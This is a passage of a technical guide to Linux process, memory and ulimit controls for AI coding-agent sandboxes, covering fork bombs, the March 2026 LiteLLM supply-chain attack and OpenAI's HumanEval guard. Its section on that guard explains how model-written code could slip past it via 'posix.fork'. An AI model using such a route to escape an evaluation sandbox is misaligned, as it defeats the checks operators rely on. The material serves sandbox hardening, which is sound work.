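Gushchin (2026), in *mm*, a proposal to change how Linux handles memory shortages, describes a trade-off in when to kill a process. Killing it too early destroys work that might have finished, while waiting too long leaves the machine stuck. The background programs let operators set that balance, with the kernel's killer as a last resort. But operators have to install, update and monitor these programs, which have less information than the kernel. It is also hard to keep them working while the machine is short of memory.

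Zheng and colleagues object that such programs are too slow for coding agents, whose memory bursts often last only a second or two. But they put the reaction time at tens of milliseconds, which is short compared with such a burst. The late warning seems a bigger problem, because in a group without swap, pressure rises only once the kernel has little cache left to drop. At 3 GB per second, the fastest growth they measured, a command would fill the free 1,863 MiB in `sandbox-c` in about 0.65 seconds. A rule that waits for 30 seconds of high pressure can't help there, though it works well against slow leaks and long periods of thrashing.

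### Programmable policies

Some kernel developers want to let operators set their own out-of-memory rules with BPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Under the January 2026 version of Gushchin's proposal, an operator could install one handler for the whole machine and one for each cgroup. When a cgroup ran out of memory, the kernel would try that cgroup's handler first, then those of the cgroups above it, until one freed some memory. If none did, the normal OOM killer would take over.

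A handler could, for example, kill the newest tool call and spare the harness. With further kernel changes, it might free memory by deleting files from a tmpfs instead of killing a process. The proposal would also let a BPF program act on pressure figures without a separate background program.

In *Controlling memory management with BPF*, a report from a developers' meeting, Corbet (2026) wrote that as of mid-May 2026 the standard kernel had not accepted any of the many proposals for BPF control of memory management. Gushchin considered long-term compatibility the most important obstacle, because developers may not want to indefinitely support the points where BPF programs attach to the kernel. Gushchin thought safety was the hardest problem to solve, since a faulty BPF program could leave the machine unable to reclaim memory.

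Zheng and colleagues' system depends on separate patches that slow or protect groups instead of choosing what to kill. Those patches were still a request for comments in late May. In *mm*, a reply to the patches' developer, Hocko (2026) asked why a normal program couldn't get the same result by adjusting the existing memory protections while the group runs. Operators can already make those adjustments on a standard kernel, though a normal program reacts more slowly than code inside the kernel.

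## Process-count limits, fork bombs and leftover processes

A memory limit does not directly cap the number of processes in a sandbox. Thousands of small processes can fit in a few gigabytes of memory, competing for processor time and using up the IDs that the kernel needs for new processes. Heo's reason for a separate process-count controller is that a fork bomb is likely to run out of process IDs before it runs out of memory.

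### The pids controller

In the earlier example, the `pids.max` setting limits the agent's commands in `sandbox-a` to 200 processes and threads. When one of those commands tries to start a process or thread, the kernel adds one to the count for `commands` and for every group above it. If this pushes any count over its limit, the kernel undoes the additions and refuses the request with the error `EAGAIN`.

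When this limit is reached, the existing 200 processes and threads keep running, and another can start once one of them has ended.

Threads count toward process limits because the kernel gives each one its own ID. Node.js often runs about ten threads per process, so 20 Node.js processes can fill a limit of 200 while `ps` lists only 20 entries.

EAGAIN stands for "Resource temporarily unavailable", but programs report it in different ways:

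| Program | Typical message |
|---|---|
| Bash | `fork: retry: Resource temporarily unavailable` |
| Python, starting a process | `BlockingIOError: [Errno 11] Resource temporarily unavailable` |
| Python, starting a thread | `RuntimeError: can't start new thread` |
| Node.js | `spawn git EAGAIN` |
| Java | `OutOfMemoryError: unable to create native thread` |

An agent that gets the Java message may look for a memory problem. The word "temporarily" can also mislead an agent into repeating a command that will fail again.

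The `max` counter in `pids.events` shows how often the group has hit the limit. A harness can read it before and after each command and add a line to the result, such as "The limit of 200 processes and threads blocked 37 attempts to start another." To choose a limit, an operator can run typical tasks and read `pids.peak`, the highest number of processes and threads the group has had at once. Docker doesn't set this limit unless the operator passes `--pids-limit`.

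A group can exceed `pids.max` if someone lowers the limit below the current count or moves more processes in. Heo explains that the kernel allows both and blocks only new forks. A harness can therefore get into a full sandbox by forking in its own group and then moving the child into `commands`, where it starts a shell as the 201st process. The shell can't fork, but it can run its built-in commands or replace itself with one other program, as with `exec ps`. If the harness instead uses `clone3` to create the process directly in `commands`, the call fails with EAGAIN.

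### The limit per user

The ulimit for processes, which the kernel calls RLIMIT_NPROC and the shell sets with `ulimit -u`, is older than the cgroup limit. Each process has its own RLIMIT_NPROC value, but the kernel compares it with the total number of processes and threads that the process's user ID has across the machine. According to *getrlimit(2)* in the Linux man-pages, a fork fails with EAGAIN once that total reaches the limit.

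Suppose two containers run their agents under user ID 1000, each with `ulimit -u 200`. If the first agent's tests use 150 processes and threads, the second agent can have only 50. Any fork beyond that fails, and `ps` in the second container shows nothing unusual because it lists only that container's processes.

Gladkov (2021) gave a more extreme example in *Count rlimits in each user namespace*. A service runs a program that never forks, so it sets the limit to one process. The program starts in one container, but the service can't start it in a second container under the same user ID. Using a different ID for each container avoids this, but then file ownership no longer matches when someone copies files between containers.

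Gladkov's solution uses user namespaces, which give a container its own set of user IDs, so user 0 (root) inside the container can be an ordinary user on the host. The kernel now counts processes separately for each user ID in each user namespace. The developer Biederman described this as the existing behaviour in February 2022. Two containers with their own user namespaces can therefore each have 200 processes under ID 1000.

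When containers have their own user namespaces, their processes also count towards the process limit of the account that created those namespaces. If that account has a limit of 300, two containers can't both reach 200 processes. Gladkov's patch *Reimplement RLIMIT_NPROC on top of ucounts* (2021) states that no namespace can exceed the limit set for the one above it. Docker doesn't give containers their own user namespaces by default, so containers with default settings can still interfere with each other.

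RLIMIT_NPROC does not apply to processes that have real user ID 0 or either the CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_RESOURCE capability. Capabilities are parts of root's powers that the kernel can grant separately. Commands in containers often run as root, so setting the limit with `ulimit -u` often has no effect on them. However, the check in the mainline kernel source exempts only the host's root user and capabilities that are valid on the host. Root in a container with its own user namespace is an ordinary user on the host, so the limit does apply to it.

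A program that can switch between user IDs can spread its processes across them. The kernel guide *User namespaces and resource control* warns that this makes some limits ineffective, and recommends memory cgroups on any system where untrusted users can create user namespaces. `pids.max` doesn't have this weakness because it counts every process in the group, whatever its user ID. It also applies to root. It is the better limit for a Linux sandbox, though `ulimit -u` is useful where cgroups aren't available.

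### Limits for the whole machine

Two more limits apply to the whole host. `threads-max` caps the total number of threads. The kernel sets it at startup so that the threads' basic structures can fill at most an eighth of RAM, according to Sysctl Explorer's *threads-max*. At 16 KiB per thread, that allows about 49,000 threads on the example host with 6 GiB. `pid_max` is the value at which process IDs wrap around, and it also caps the number of processes and threads, according to Kerrisk's *proc.5*. It is normally 32,768 by default and can be raised to about 4 million on 64-bit machines.

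If a sandbox uses up either one, nobody on the host can start a process, including an administrator trying to log in. Twenty sandboxes with a `pids.max` of 2,000 each could together reach 40,000, more than the default `pid_max`.

An agent can't tell from the error which limit it hit, because all four return EAGAIN, as Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* explains:

| Limit | What it covers | Who else can use it up |
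|---|---|---|
| `pids.max` | One cgroup and the groups below it | Nobody outside the group |
| `ulimit -u` | One user ID, in one user namespace and those below it | Other sandboxes with the same ID |
| `threads-max` | The whole machine | Everyone |
| `pid_max` | The whole machine | Everyone |

If `pids.events` hasn't changed in the sandbox's group or any group above it, the cause is probably one of the other three.

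### How fast a fork bomb grows

In a simple fork bomb, every copy starts one more copy at each step, so the number of processes doubles:

```
processes after n steps = 2ⁿ
```

The table assumes that each copy is a small Python process that uses 15 MB of its own.

| Steps | Processes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 MB |
| 8 | 256 | 3.8 GB |
| 9 | 512 | 7.7 GB |
| 13 | 8,192 | 123 GB |
| 14 | 16,384 | 246 GB |

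The fork bomb reaches 512 processes after nine steps and passes 11,000 after 14. If each step takes a tenth of a second, 14 steps take 1.4 seconds, which is too fast for a person to react.

Suppose a fork bomb whose copies use about 15 MB each runs in a sandbox with 4 GB of memory and a limit of 512 processes. Memory runs out at about 266 copies, before the bomb reaches the process limit. The OOM killer then kills one copy at a time while the others start replacements, unless the operator has configured it to kill the whole cgroup. A limit of 200 processes would stop this bomb at 3 GB. But 200 ordinary test workers of 500 MB each would need 100 GB, so a process limit can't replace a memory limit.

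A memory limit can't replace a process limit either. After a fork, parent and child share the same memory until one of them writes to it, so the child at first needs little memory beyond the kernel's records for it. If each child adds 0.2 MB, a 4 GB limit allows 20,000 of them.

Even with both limits, the copies keep running and trying to fork. They use as much processor time as the kernel gives them, so the sandbox needs a CPU weight or quota as well.

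### The LiteLLM attack

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM is a library that lets programs use models from many companies. The attacker gained access through a publishing token exposed by a compromised security scanner, Trivy, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The malware searched for passwords and keys and sent them to a server.

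One of the machines that downloaded the compromised LiteLLM release was a laptop at FutureSearch, an AI company. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* identifies the engineer as Callum McMahon. The Cursor editor had launched a tool server, a small local program that gives a model extra tools. The server depended on LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so its launcher downloaded the newest one, then six minutes old, without McMahon asking for it.

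The timeline comes from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, which includes the conversation with Claude Code:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | Cursor's tool server pulls it in |
| 11:07 | The malware tries to install itself permanently |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the laptop off, with about 11,000 processes running |
| 11:13 | McMahon and Claude Code start investigating |
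| 11:40 | They find the malware in the LiteLLM package |
| 12:00 | McMahon emails PyPI and LiteLLM's developers |

The litellm 1.82.8 package contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. That file launched another Python process to steal data, and each new process ran the file again and launched another. The attacker probably didn't intend this fork bomb, which FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls a bug in the malware.

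McMahon's process limit was too high to help. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* gives it as 16,000, which McMahon had chosen for machine-learning work. Even 11,000 processes at 15 MB each would need 165 GB, and the laptop had 48 GB.

Claude Code at first got the cause wrong. McMahon had seen thousands of Python commands with encoded text, and the agent replied that this was a normal way for coding tools to pass scripts to Python. It blamed a runaway loop, probably in Claude Code, and suggested adding `ulimit -u 2048` to the shell's startup file. It then suspected a faulty Cursor update and suggested the same limit. McMahon didn't believe the first explanation and kept asking, and a search of the installed packages then found the file.

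The laptop ran macOS, which has no cgroups, so a ulimit was one of the few ways to limit processes without a virtual machine. A limit of 2,048 processes might have kept the laptop usable, since that many 15 MB processes need about 31 GB. But a ulimit set in the shell's startup file applies only to programs started from a terminal. If McMahon had opened Cursor from the desktop, the limit wouldn't have applied to the tool server.

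### What a silent limit would have hidden

In a Linux sandbox with a `pids.max` of 200, the same fork bomb would have stopped at 200 processes, and the machine would probably have stayed up. The limit wouldn't reliably have prevented the credential theft, which needs only a few processes. FutureSearch told anyone with the package to assume that the attacker had their credentials.

The crash also helped McMahon, who would otherwise not have noticed the malware. The forced shutdown interrupted the malware's permanent installation, leaving an empty file. According to InfoQ, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before blocking them 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes.

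A process limit that nobody monitors could therefore have made this attack harder to detect. The agent would have seen a few "Resource temporarily unavailable" errors and perhaps run fewer test workers. But omitting the limit isn't a good solution, because a crash also destroys evidence. In this case, the forced shutdown left almost no record of which processes had been running.

A better solution is to connect the limit to an alarm. The kernel can notify a program when `pids.events` changes, and if the count jumps by hundreds within seconds, the harness can freeze the group:

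```
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-a/commands/cgroup.freeze
```

Freezing a cgroup stops its processes from running or sending more data but keeps them in memory, so someone can list them and see what they were doing. A test runner with too many workers can also set off the process-count alarm, but the command lines of the frozen processes will usually show whether that was the cause.

PyPI also recommends a delay before installing new releases. An installer set to skip releases less than three days old would not have selected this version.

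### Accidental fork bombs

Agent software can also cause runaway processes without an attacker. The following three cases are reports by individual users.

*Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, a summary of a developer's blog post, describes a fork bomb caused by a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain event. The developer's hook started two more copies of Claude Code in the background at the start of each session. Anthropic's documentation confirms that such a hook runs whenever a session begins or resumes, so each copy started two more. By morning there were hundreds of copies and the computer no longer responded. The model charges came to about $600, and would have been higher if the computer hadn't run out of memory. A process limit would have capped the number of copies but not their spending. Agents that can start other agents also need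 a spending limit, because even twenty copies could have called the model all night.

Another user's Claude Code filled the process limit on a Mac. According to *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, Claude Code regularly ran `pgrep` to find its child processes, but the Mac had an old third-party version that ignored the filter and listed every process. The user thinks Claude Code then ran `pgrep` again for each result. The user couldn't open a terminal or even a new browser tab to investigate.

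The user then started Claude Code from a script that set `ulimit -u 1000`. The next time the bug appeared, Claude Code hit its limit, but other programs had higher limits and could still start processes, so the user was able to trace the problem to one Claude Code process and kill it. That brought the count back to about 542. Since the count covers the whole account, the limit of 1,000 had left Claude Code room for only about 460 processes.

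The third report, *Cursor Git automation possibly fork-bombing my system*, describes a memory problem that looked like a fork bomb. The user had made a code change on Linux involving the word "yes". Cursor put the word into a Git command in a way that made the shell run `yes`, a program that prints the same line forever, and the shell tried to store all the output. The user's process list shows one shell with about 180 GiB of memory after five minutes of processor time. A memory limit would have stopped the shell early, but a process limit would have had no effect.

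### When a timeout leaves processes behind

When a command exceeds its time limit, a simple harness kills only the shell, and the kernel doesn't automatically kill the shell's children. If the command was `pytest -n 4`, pytest and its four workers can keep running as orphan processes.

The kernel gives each orphan a new parent, normally process 1 of the container, according to the Linux man page *pid_namespaces(7)*. The orphans keep their memory and network ports and stay in the cgroup. In `sandbox-c`, with its 2,048 MiB limit, three orphaned workers would still hold 1,500 MiB and the harness would hold 185 MiB. If the agent reran the tests, three new workers would have to share the remaining 363 MiB. The kernel would soon kill a process, even though the same tests fit in memory on the first run.

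A development server left over from an earlier command still holds its port, so the next server fails with "Address already in use". The agent may then change the port number in the project to get around the error.

Orphaned processes can also keep the output pipe open after the timeout, so a harness that reads until the pipe closes will go on waiting even though it has killed the shell.

Such leftovers can last for days. While investigating the LiteLLM crash, Claude Code found 14 orphaned Python processes in a report from an earlier shutdown of the same laptop. Seven of them were about 38 hours old, and all 14 were waiting for data from a pipe whose other end had gone. The processes were unrelated to the malware, which didn't exist yet when those seven started.

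### Zombies

When a process ends, the kernel keeps a small record with its exit code until the parent collects it, which is called reaping. A process that has ended but hasn't been reaped is a zombie. A zombie runs no code and uses hardly any memory, but it keeps its process ID and counts towards `pids.max` and `ulimit -u`. Killing it has no effect, since it has already ended.

Heo notes that a zombie stays tied to its cgroup but doesn't appear in `cgroup.procs`. A group may therefore list five processes there while `pids.current` is 200. `ps` shows zombies with the state `Z` and the label `<defunct>`.

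The usual remedy is to end the parent process. Process 1 then adopts the zombies and should reap them. The user with the faulty `pgrep` cleared thousands of zombies this way, because nearly all of them were children of one Claude Code process.

In many containers, however, process 1 is a program like `sleep infinity`, which keeps the container running but never reaps zombies. If each timed-out test run leaves behind pytest and four workers, and they later exit, the container gains five zombies per timeout. After about 40 timeouts, the zombies fill a limit of 200 processes, and the agent can't even run `ls`. Docker's `--init` option avoids this by making process 1 a small program that reaps orphans.

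### Ending everything a command started

A harness has several ways to stop a command, and they differ mainly in which processes they miss:

| What the harness does | What ends | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the shell | The shell | All the programs the shell started |
| Kills the process group | The shell and every process still in its group | Programs that have moved to their own group |
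| Ends the container's first process | Everything in the container | The whole container stops |
| Writes `1` to `cgroup.kill` | Everything in the cgroup and the groups below it | Work in other cgroups |

Child processes inherit their parent's process group, which is separate from a cgroup, and one call can send a signal to every process in the group. The harness has to start the shell in a new process group, because otherwise the shell shares the harness's group and the signal kills the harness too. In Python, `start_new_session=True` creates the new group and `os.killpg` sends the signal. This needs no special privileges and also works on macOS.

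But any program can leave its process group, and background services normally do. An interactive shell also gives each job its own group, so a harness that keeps one shell open between tool calls may miss the job it is supposed to stop.

Ending process 1 is more thorough, because the kernel then sends SIGKILL to every other process in the container's PID namespace (its private set of process IDs). The SIGKILL that ends process 1 has to come from outside the container, since processes inside can't kill their own process 1 that way. The agent then loses its open sessions and running servers, and sometimes its files. A harness with enough privileges can instead start each command in its own PID namespace, so that ending the first process there stops only that command.

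`cgroup.kill` does the same for a cgroup:

```
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-c/commands/cgroup.kill
```

`cgroup.kill` kills every process in the cgroup, regardless of its process group or session. According to Heo, the kernel also handles forks that happen during the kill, so a fork bomb can't escape by forking. A script that reads `cgroup.procs` and kills the processes one by one often fails against a fork bomb, because each kill frees a place under `pids.max` that a surviving copy can fill before the script gets to the next process.

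The harness must be in a different group, as it is in `sandbox-c`, and needs write access to the file. If it uses one group for all commands, it will also kill a server that the agent wanted to keep. The harness can avoid this by creating a separate child group for each tool call, if the container software allows it. If a command started containers through the host's Docker service, those containers are in other groups, so the harness has to stop them separately.

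It is best to try SIGTERM first, so that programs can save their work and remove lock files. A careful timeout works like this:

1. The harness sends SIGTERM to the command's process group.
2. It waits a few seconds.
3. It writes `1` to `cgroup.kill` in the command's cgroup.
4. It waits until `cgroup.events` shows `populated 0`, which means that no live process is left in the group.
5. It returns the output so far and tells the model that the command ran out of time.

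The harness can then delete the command's group, even if it still contains zombies. Those zombies still count towards the limits of the groups above it until their parent process reaps them.

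## Ulimits: limits on each single process

The kernel keeps a separate set of 16 ulimits for every process. It checks most of them against that process alone, so they can't cap the total resources a tool call uses. But they cover some things that cgroups don't, such as the number of files a process has open, and a harness can set them without root privileges or access to the cgroup tree.

### Soft and hard limits

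Each ulimit has two values. The kernel enforces the soft limit, and the hard limit is its ceiling. An ordinary process can set its soft limit anywhere from zero up to the hard limit. It can also lower its hard limit, but it can't raise it again. These Bash commands show the rules for open files:

```
ulimit -Sn 256     # soft limit: works
ulimit -Hn 1024    # hard limit: works, with no way back
ulimit -Sn 1024    # works, because the hard limit allows it
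ulimit -Hn 4096    # fails: "Operation not permitted"
```

Without `S` or `H`, the command sets both values, so a user who types `ulimit -n 256` can't reverse it in that shell.

A script can raise its own soft limit, so a harness has to lower the hard limit to restrict an agent's commands. Raising a hard limit requires the capability CAP_SYS_RESOURCE on the host. Docker withholds it by default, so even root can't raise a hard limit in an ordinary container, though it can in a privileged one.

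A child process inherits both values at the fork and keeps them through the exec. Changing the shell's limit later doesn't affect pytest workers that are already running.

The `prlimit` program changes the limits of a running process, and `/proc/<PID>/limits` lists them:

```
prlimit --pid 5140 --nofile=512:1024
```

According to the Linux man-pages, a process that changes another process's limits needs either CAP_SYS_RESOURCE or the same user and group IDs as the target. If the harness and its commands share an account and can see each other's processes, a script can therefore lower the harness's limits as well as its own. The kernel accepts a limit below current use. For example, a process with 300 open files whose limit is lowered to 100 keeps those files but usually can't open another.

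### Setting the limits before the command starts

If a harness sets limits on itself and then forks, it has to live with the same hard limits as its commands. It should set them in the child, after the fork and before the exec. In Python, the `preexec_fn` argument runs a function at that point:

```
import resource, subprocess

def set_limits():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (60, 65))
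    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_NOFILE, (1024, 1024))
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CORE, (0, 0))

subprocess.run(["bash", "-c", command], preexec_fn=set_limits)
```

In each pair, the first number is the soft limit and the second is the hard limit. *Running Untrusted Python Code* gives a similar function that limits address space, CPU time and file size.

Python's documentation warns that `preexec_fn` can cause a deadlock in a program with several threads, and many harnesses have several. Such a harness can start `prlimit` instead, which sets the limits on itself and then execs the shell:

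```
prlimit --cpu=60:65 --nofile=1024:1024 --core=0:0 bash -c "pytest -n 4"
```

For a harness outside the container, `docker run` has a `--ulimit` option.

### What happens at each limit

The table follows the manual page for `getrlimit` and adds Bash's options. A file descriptor is the number a process uses to refer to an open file, pipe or network connection.

| Limit | Bash option | Unit in the system call | What happens at the limit |
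|---|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_AS`, address space | `-v` | Bytes | New reservations fail with ENOMEM. If the stack can't grow, SIGSEGV normally kills the process |
| `RLIMIT_DATA`, program data | `-d` | Bytes | Requests for more data memory fail with ENOMEM |
| `RLIMIT_STACK`, main stack | `-s` | Bytes | SIGSEGV, usually reported as "Segmentation fault" |
| `RLIMIT_CPU`, processor time | `-t` | Seconds | SIGXCPU at the soft limit, SIGKILL at the hard limit |
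| `RLIMIT_NOFILE`, open files | `-n` | Highest descriptor number plus one | Opening another file fails with EMFILE ("Too many open files") |
| `RLIMIT_CORE`, core dump | `-c` | Bytes | The kernel cuts the dump short, or writes none if the limit is 0 |
| `RLIMIT_MEMLOCK`, memory locked in RAM | `-l` | Bytes | Locking more memory fails, usually with ENOMEM |

Bash takes the memory limits in KiB, while the system call takes bytes. An operator who copies 1073741824, the number of bytes in 1 GiB, from a Python script into `ulimit -v` gets a limit of 1 TiB.

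The stack limit has two side effects. It determines how much room a new program has for its command-line arguments, so a low value can cause the error "Argument list too long". It also normally sets how much address space each new thread reserves for its stack. With the common value of 8 MiB, 128 threads reserve 1 GiB for their stacks.

Linux also has `RLIMIT_RSS`, which Bash sets with `ulimit -m`. It nominally limits resident memory but has had no effect since Linux 2.4.30. Bash still accepts the command without an error. An engineer on V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js and Chrome, once recommended it as a workaround for an address-space problem, and the user replied that it doesn't limit memory.

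### Why limits per process don't limit a sandbox

An address-space limit of 1 GiB lets 64 processes reserve 64 GiB in total. To guarantee that 64 processes stay within the 2 GiB of `sandbox-c`, an operator would have to limit each to 32 MiB, but a single test worker there needs 500 MiB.

OpenJDK's *JDK 7112912*, a bug report about Java, describes a computing cluster that divided memory this way. Each machine had 48 GB of RAM and room for 12 jobs, so the administrators gave each job an address-space limit of about 4 GB. The limit applied separately to each process, so a job with three processes could have used 12 GB. But Java failed to start, even to print its version number, because its default maximum heap was a quarter of the machine's RAM and it tried to reserve all 12 GB.

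### Programs that reserve more than they use

Java's developers later fixed that bug, but many current programs also reserve large ranges of addresses. This lets a program keep its data in one continuous range or detect stray memory accesses. These are some examples of what programs reserve and what they print when they can't:

| Program | What it reserves | Message under a low limit |
|---|---|---|
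| Go 1.14 | About 600 MB for its memory index | "failed to reserve page summary memory" |
| Node.js running WebAssembly | About 10 GB for each WebAssembly memory | "Out of memory: wasm memory" |
| Java 6 and 7 | Often a quarter of RAM | "Could not reserve enough space for object heap" |
| A build with AddressSanitizer | 16 to 20 TB | "Perhaps you're using ulimit -v" |

The first row comes from a 2020 bug report to Go's developers. Under a limit of 512 MB, a web program that had worked with Go 1.13.9 crashed at startup with Go 1.14. With Go 1.15, a program that only prints one word reserves about 750 MB. It crashes under a limit of 700 MB but runs under 800 MB. The developers declined to redesign the memory system around such limits and pointed out that container limits don't cause this problem. A company that distributed a Go program to many web hosts found that only about 0.5% of its users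 had a limit low enough to matter, and most had 4 GB.

A limit of 4 GB is still too low for WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled code that many JavaScript tools use internally. StackBlitz's *Chasing Memory Bugs through V8 and WebAssembly* explains that V8 reserves 10 GiB of addresses for each WebAssembly memory: 4 GiB for the memory itself, 2 GiB of unusable addresses before it and 4 GiB after it. If a compiler bug produces a wrong address, the access will probably land in an unusable area, and the processor will stop it. Node.js' *disable wasm trap handler* describes a program that requests ten WebAssembly pages, or 640 KiB, and fails under a limit of about 5 GB.

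The user may not know that a program contains WebAssembly. In *Out of memory*, a thread on the forum of the web server OpenLiteSpeed, a Node.js program worked in a terminal but failed under the server, which had a default limit of 2 GB. The failure came from Node.js's built-in code for web requests, which contains WebAssembly. In an issue copied by Lightrun, a developer couldn't run the build tool webpack and traced the problem to a 5 GB ulimit set "for safety".

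Node.js's `--disable-wasm-trap-handler` option avoids the large reservation but makes WebAssembly slower. In March 2026 V8 gained a function that lets Node.js detect the shortage and avoid the reservation automatically, so newer releases may not fail. The option doesn't help with ordinary worker threads. *Workers affected by V8 aborting on virtual allocation failure* (trevnorris, 2019) reports that each thread reserved 128 MB for compiled code. The process crashed at 38 threads under an 8 GB limit but could start more than 500 without one.

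No practical address-space limit leaves room for a program built with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that finds memory errors in C and C++ code. AddressSanitizer records which memory is valid in a huge table, most of which the program never touches (AFL++, *Notes for Asan*). LLVM's *Clang 3.6 documentation* put the table's size at more than 16 TB. In *ASAN doesn't work with (soft) ulimit on virtual memory*, Serebryany (2013), one of AddressSanitizer's developers, said it needed about 20 TB and told a user to ask the administrators to relax their limit.

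### How the error misleads an agent

An agent that sees "Out of memory" will probably check memory use. `free` shows plenty of RAM, the process is small, and the cgroup's `memory.events` file hasn't changed. This is because the kernel refused the reservation before the program used any of the memory. The agent may then downgrade Node.js or rewrite correct code. With Java, it may raise the maximum heap size, which makes the reservation larger.

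Some error messages suggest the wrong cause. In OpenJDK's *JDK 8049108*, Java failed under a 2 GB limit on a machine with more than 50 GB of free RAM, and its error report suggested that the machine had run out of physical memory or swap. The same command, with the heap capped at 256 MB, worked on a machine with half as much RAM, because Java sized some of its internal data according to the machine's total RAM.

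According to a bug report, GHC, the main Haskell compiler, started under a limit of 1,000,000 KiB but crashed under a slightly higher limit of 1,048,576 KiB. It apparently reserved as much of the allowed space as it could and left too little for a thread's stack. GHC then printed an internal error with a request to report a compiler bug. In Python, the same shortage can produce the error "can't start new thread", which looks like the result of a process limit.

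The agent can check for this cause in one step, provided it runs the check in the same environment as the failing program:

```
grep "address space" /proc/self/limits
```

If the result isn't `unlimited`, the limit is a likely cause. A harness that sets a limit should report it whenever a command fails with a memory error.

Ian Lance Taylor, a Go developer, wrote in 2011 that most people who use `ulimit -v` want to stop a program from making their machine thrash, and don't care how much address space it reserves. The memory cgroup now does what they want. For short Python scripts, though, an address-space limit can give a more useful error, because Python can raise a `MemoryError` and print the line that tried to allocate too much, whereas a cgroup kill leaves only the word "Killed".

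`RLIMIT_DATA` is a less restrictive way to get such an error. Since Linux 4.7 it has covered most memory that programs request, but in the kernel's source code it counts only private, writable memory. This excludes the unusable areas around a WebAssembly memory but includes AddressSanitizer's table, so AddressSanitizer builds still fail.

### Counting CPU seconds

`RLIMIT_CPU` limits the total CPU time one process can use across all its threads. A process with four busy threads uses 60 seconds of CPU time in about 15 seconds of real time. A process that mostly sleeps may never reach the limit.

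When a process reaches its soft limit on CPU time, the kernel sends it SIGXCPU, which normally ends it. The shell prints "CPU time limit exceeded" and reports exit code 152. If the program catches the signal and continues, the kernel resends it every second and sends SIGKILL at the hard limit.

If the soft and hard CPU-time limits are equal, the kernel sends SIGKILL as soon as the process reaches them. This happens with `ulimit -t 60`, which sets both. The agent then gets exit code 137, as it would after a memory kill. The earlier Python example avoids this with a soft limit of 60 seconds and a hard limit of 65.

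Each child process starts with its CPU time at zero. If `make` compiles 500 files, using a new two-second compiler process for each, the build uses 1,000 CPU seconds, but no single process comes near a 60-second limit. Under the same limit, `pytest -n 4` and its four workers could use 300 CPU seconds in total. A shell loop that keeps starting short commands can run for a very long time, because only the small amount of CPU time the shell itself uses counts against its limit.

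The opposite problem arises when a harness keeps one Python process open between tool calls. If each call uses 11 CPU seconds, the sixth call passes the 60-second limit and the model loses its variables, although no single call was slow. To avoid this, the harness can read the process's CPU time before each call and use `prlimit` to set the soft limit 60 seconds above it. This works only if the hard limit is high enough.

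### The guard in OpenAI's HumanEval

Code for testing language models included ulimits before coding agents became common. In 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, with a program that ran a model's answers against unit tests. For each answer, the program started a new process, which called the function `reliability_guard` and then ran the answer.

If the caller supplied a limit in bytes, the guard set `RLIMIT_AS`, `RLIMIT_DATA` and, except on macOS, `RLIMIT_STACK` to that value. The published program didn't supply one, so by default the guard set no ulimits. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, kept this behaviour in its adaptation.

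The rest of the guard worked inside Python. It replaced functions such as `os.fork`, `os.kill` and `subprocess.Popen` with `None`, so that an answer couldn't start processes or delete the test files by accident. It also blocked the `resource` module, which Python programs use to change their ulimits. An answer written to get around the guard could do so easily, for instance by calling `posix.fork`, the same function as `os.fork`, which the guard left available in the `posix` module.

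A comment in OpenAI's code warned, "This function is NOT a security sandbox." The instructions for *HumanEval* urged users to run the program only inside a robust sandbox. OpenAI had also disabled the line that executed the answers, so users had to enable it. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI ran its own tests with gVisor, which puts an emulated system between a container and the host, and with firewall rules that blocked nearly all network connections.

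Other projects copied the guard. All Hands, the company behind the OpenHands harness, included it in its evaluation code with the warning intact. EvalPlus, a later project that tests models' code more strictly, sets a default memory limit of up to 4 GB per process, according to its *Program Execution*. An answer that runs out of memory counts as wrong.

### What cgroups don't cover

No cgroup controller limits the number of open files. `RLIMIT_NOFILE` does, and it can stop a leaking program early, such as a test that opens network connections and never closes them. Under a limit of 256, a process can use descriptors 0 to 255, and the first three are normally its input, output and error streams. The limit applies per process, so 200 processes with a limit of 1,024 each could still have 204,800 descriptors open in total.

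An agent that gets "Too many open files" from a legitimate test can raise the soft limit itself, up to the hard limit. If the harness starts a new shell for each tool call, the agent has to raise the limit in the same call that runs the test. Very high limits can slow down some older programs, which try to close every possible descriptor before they start another program. With a limit of a billion, this can take minutes.

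Cgroups have no setting for core dumps either. A core dump is a file with the memory of a crashed process. These files may contain passwords, and a test suite that keeps crashing can fill a disk with them. Setting `RLIMIT_CORE` to 0 prevents the files. On many distributions, the kernel passes the dump to another program instead of writing a file, and then it doesn't enforce the size limit, though that program may. Ulimits can also cap locked memory and, with `RLIMIT_FSIZE`, the size of a single file.

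Current agent sandboxes mostly use ulimits to fill these gaps. Scarab, a runtime for agents, uses cgroups for memory and processor time and a ulimit for open files. Its documentation also lists `pids.max` under the open-file setting, which looks like a mistake, because an agent allowed 64 open files could then have only 64 processes and threads. PraisonAI's *ResourceLimits* also includes a limit on open files in its agent framework's sandbox settings.

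Rivet's *Resource Limits* describes how agentOS, a sandbox, enforces limits in its own runtime instead of through kernel ulimits. Programs inside get the usual errors, such as EMFILE for too many open files, but each limit on open files or processes covers the whole virtual machine, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by starting more processes. Only the operator can raise the limits, and the runtime logs a warning when usage passes about 80% of a limit.

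## File sizes, disk space and resources these limits leave out

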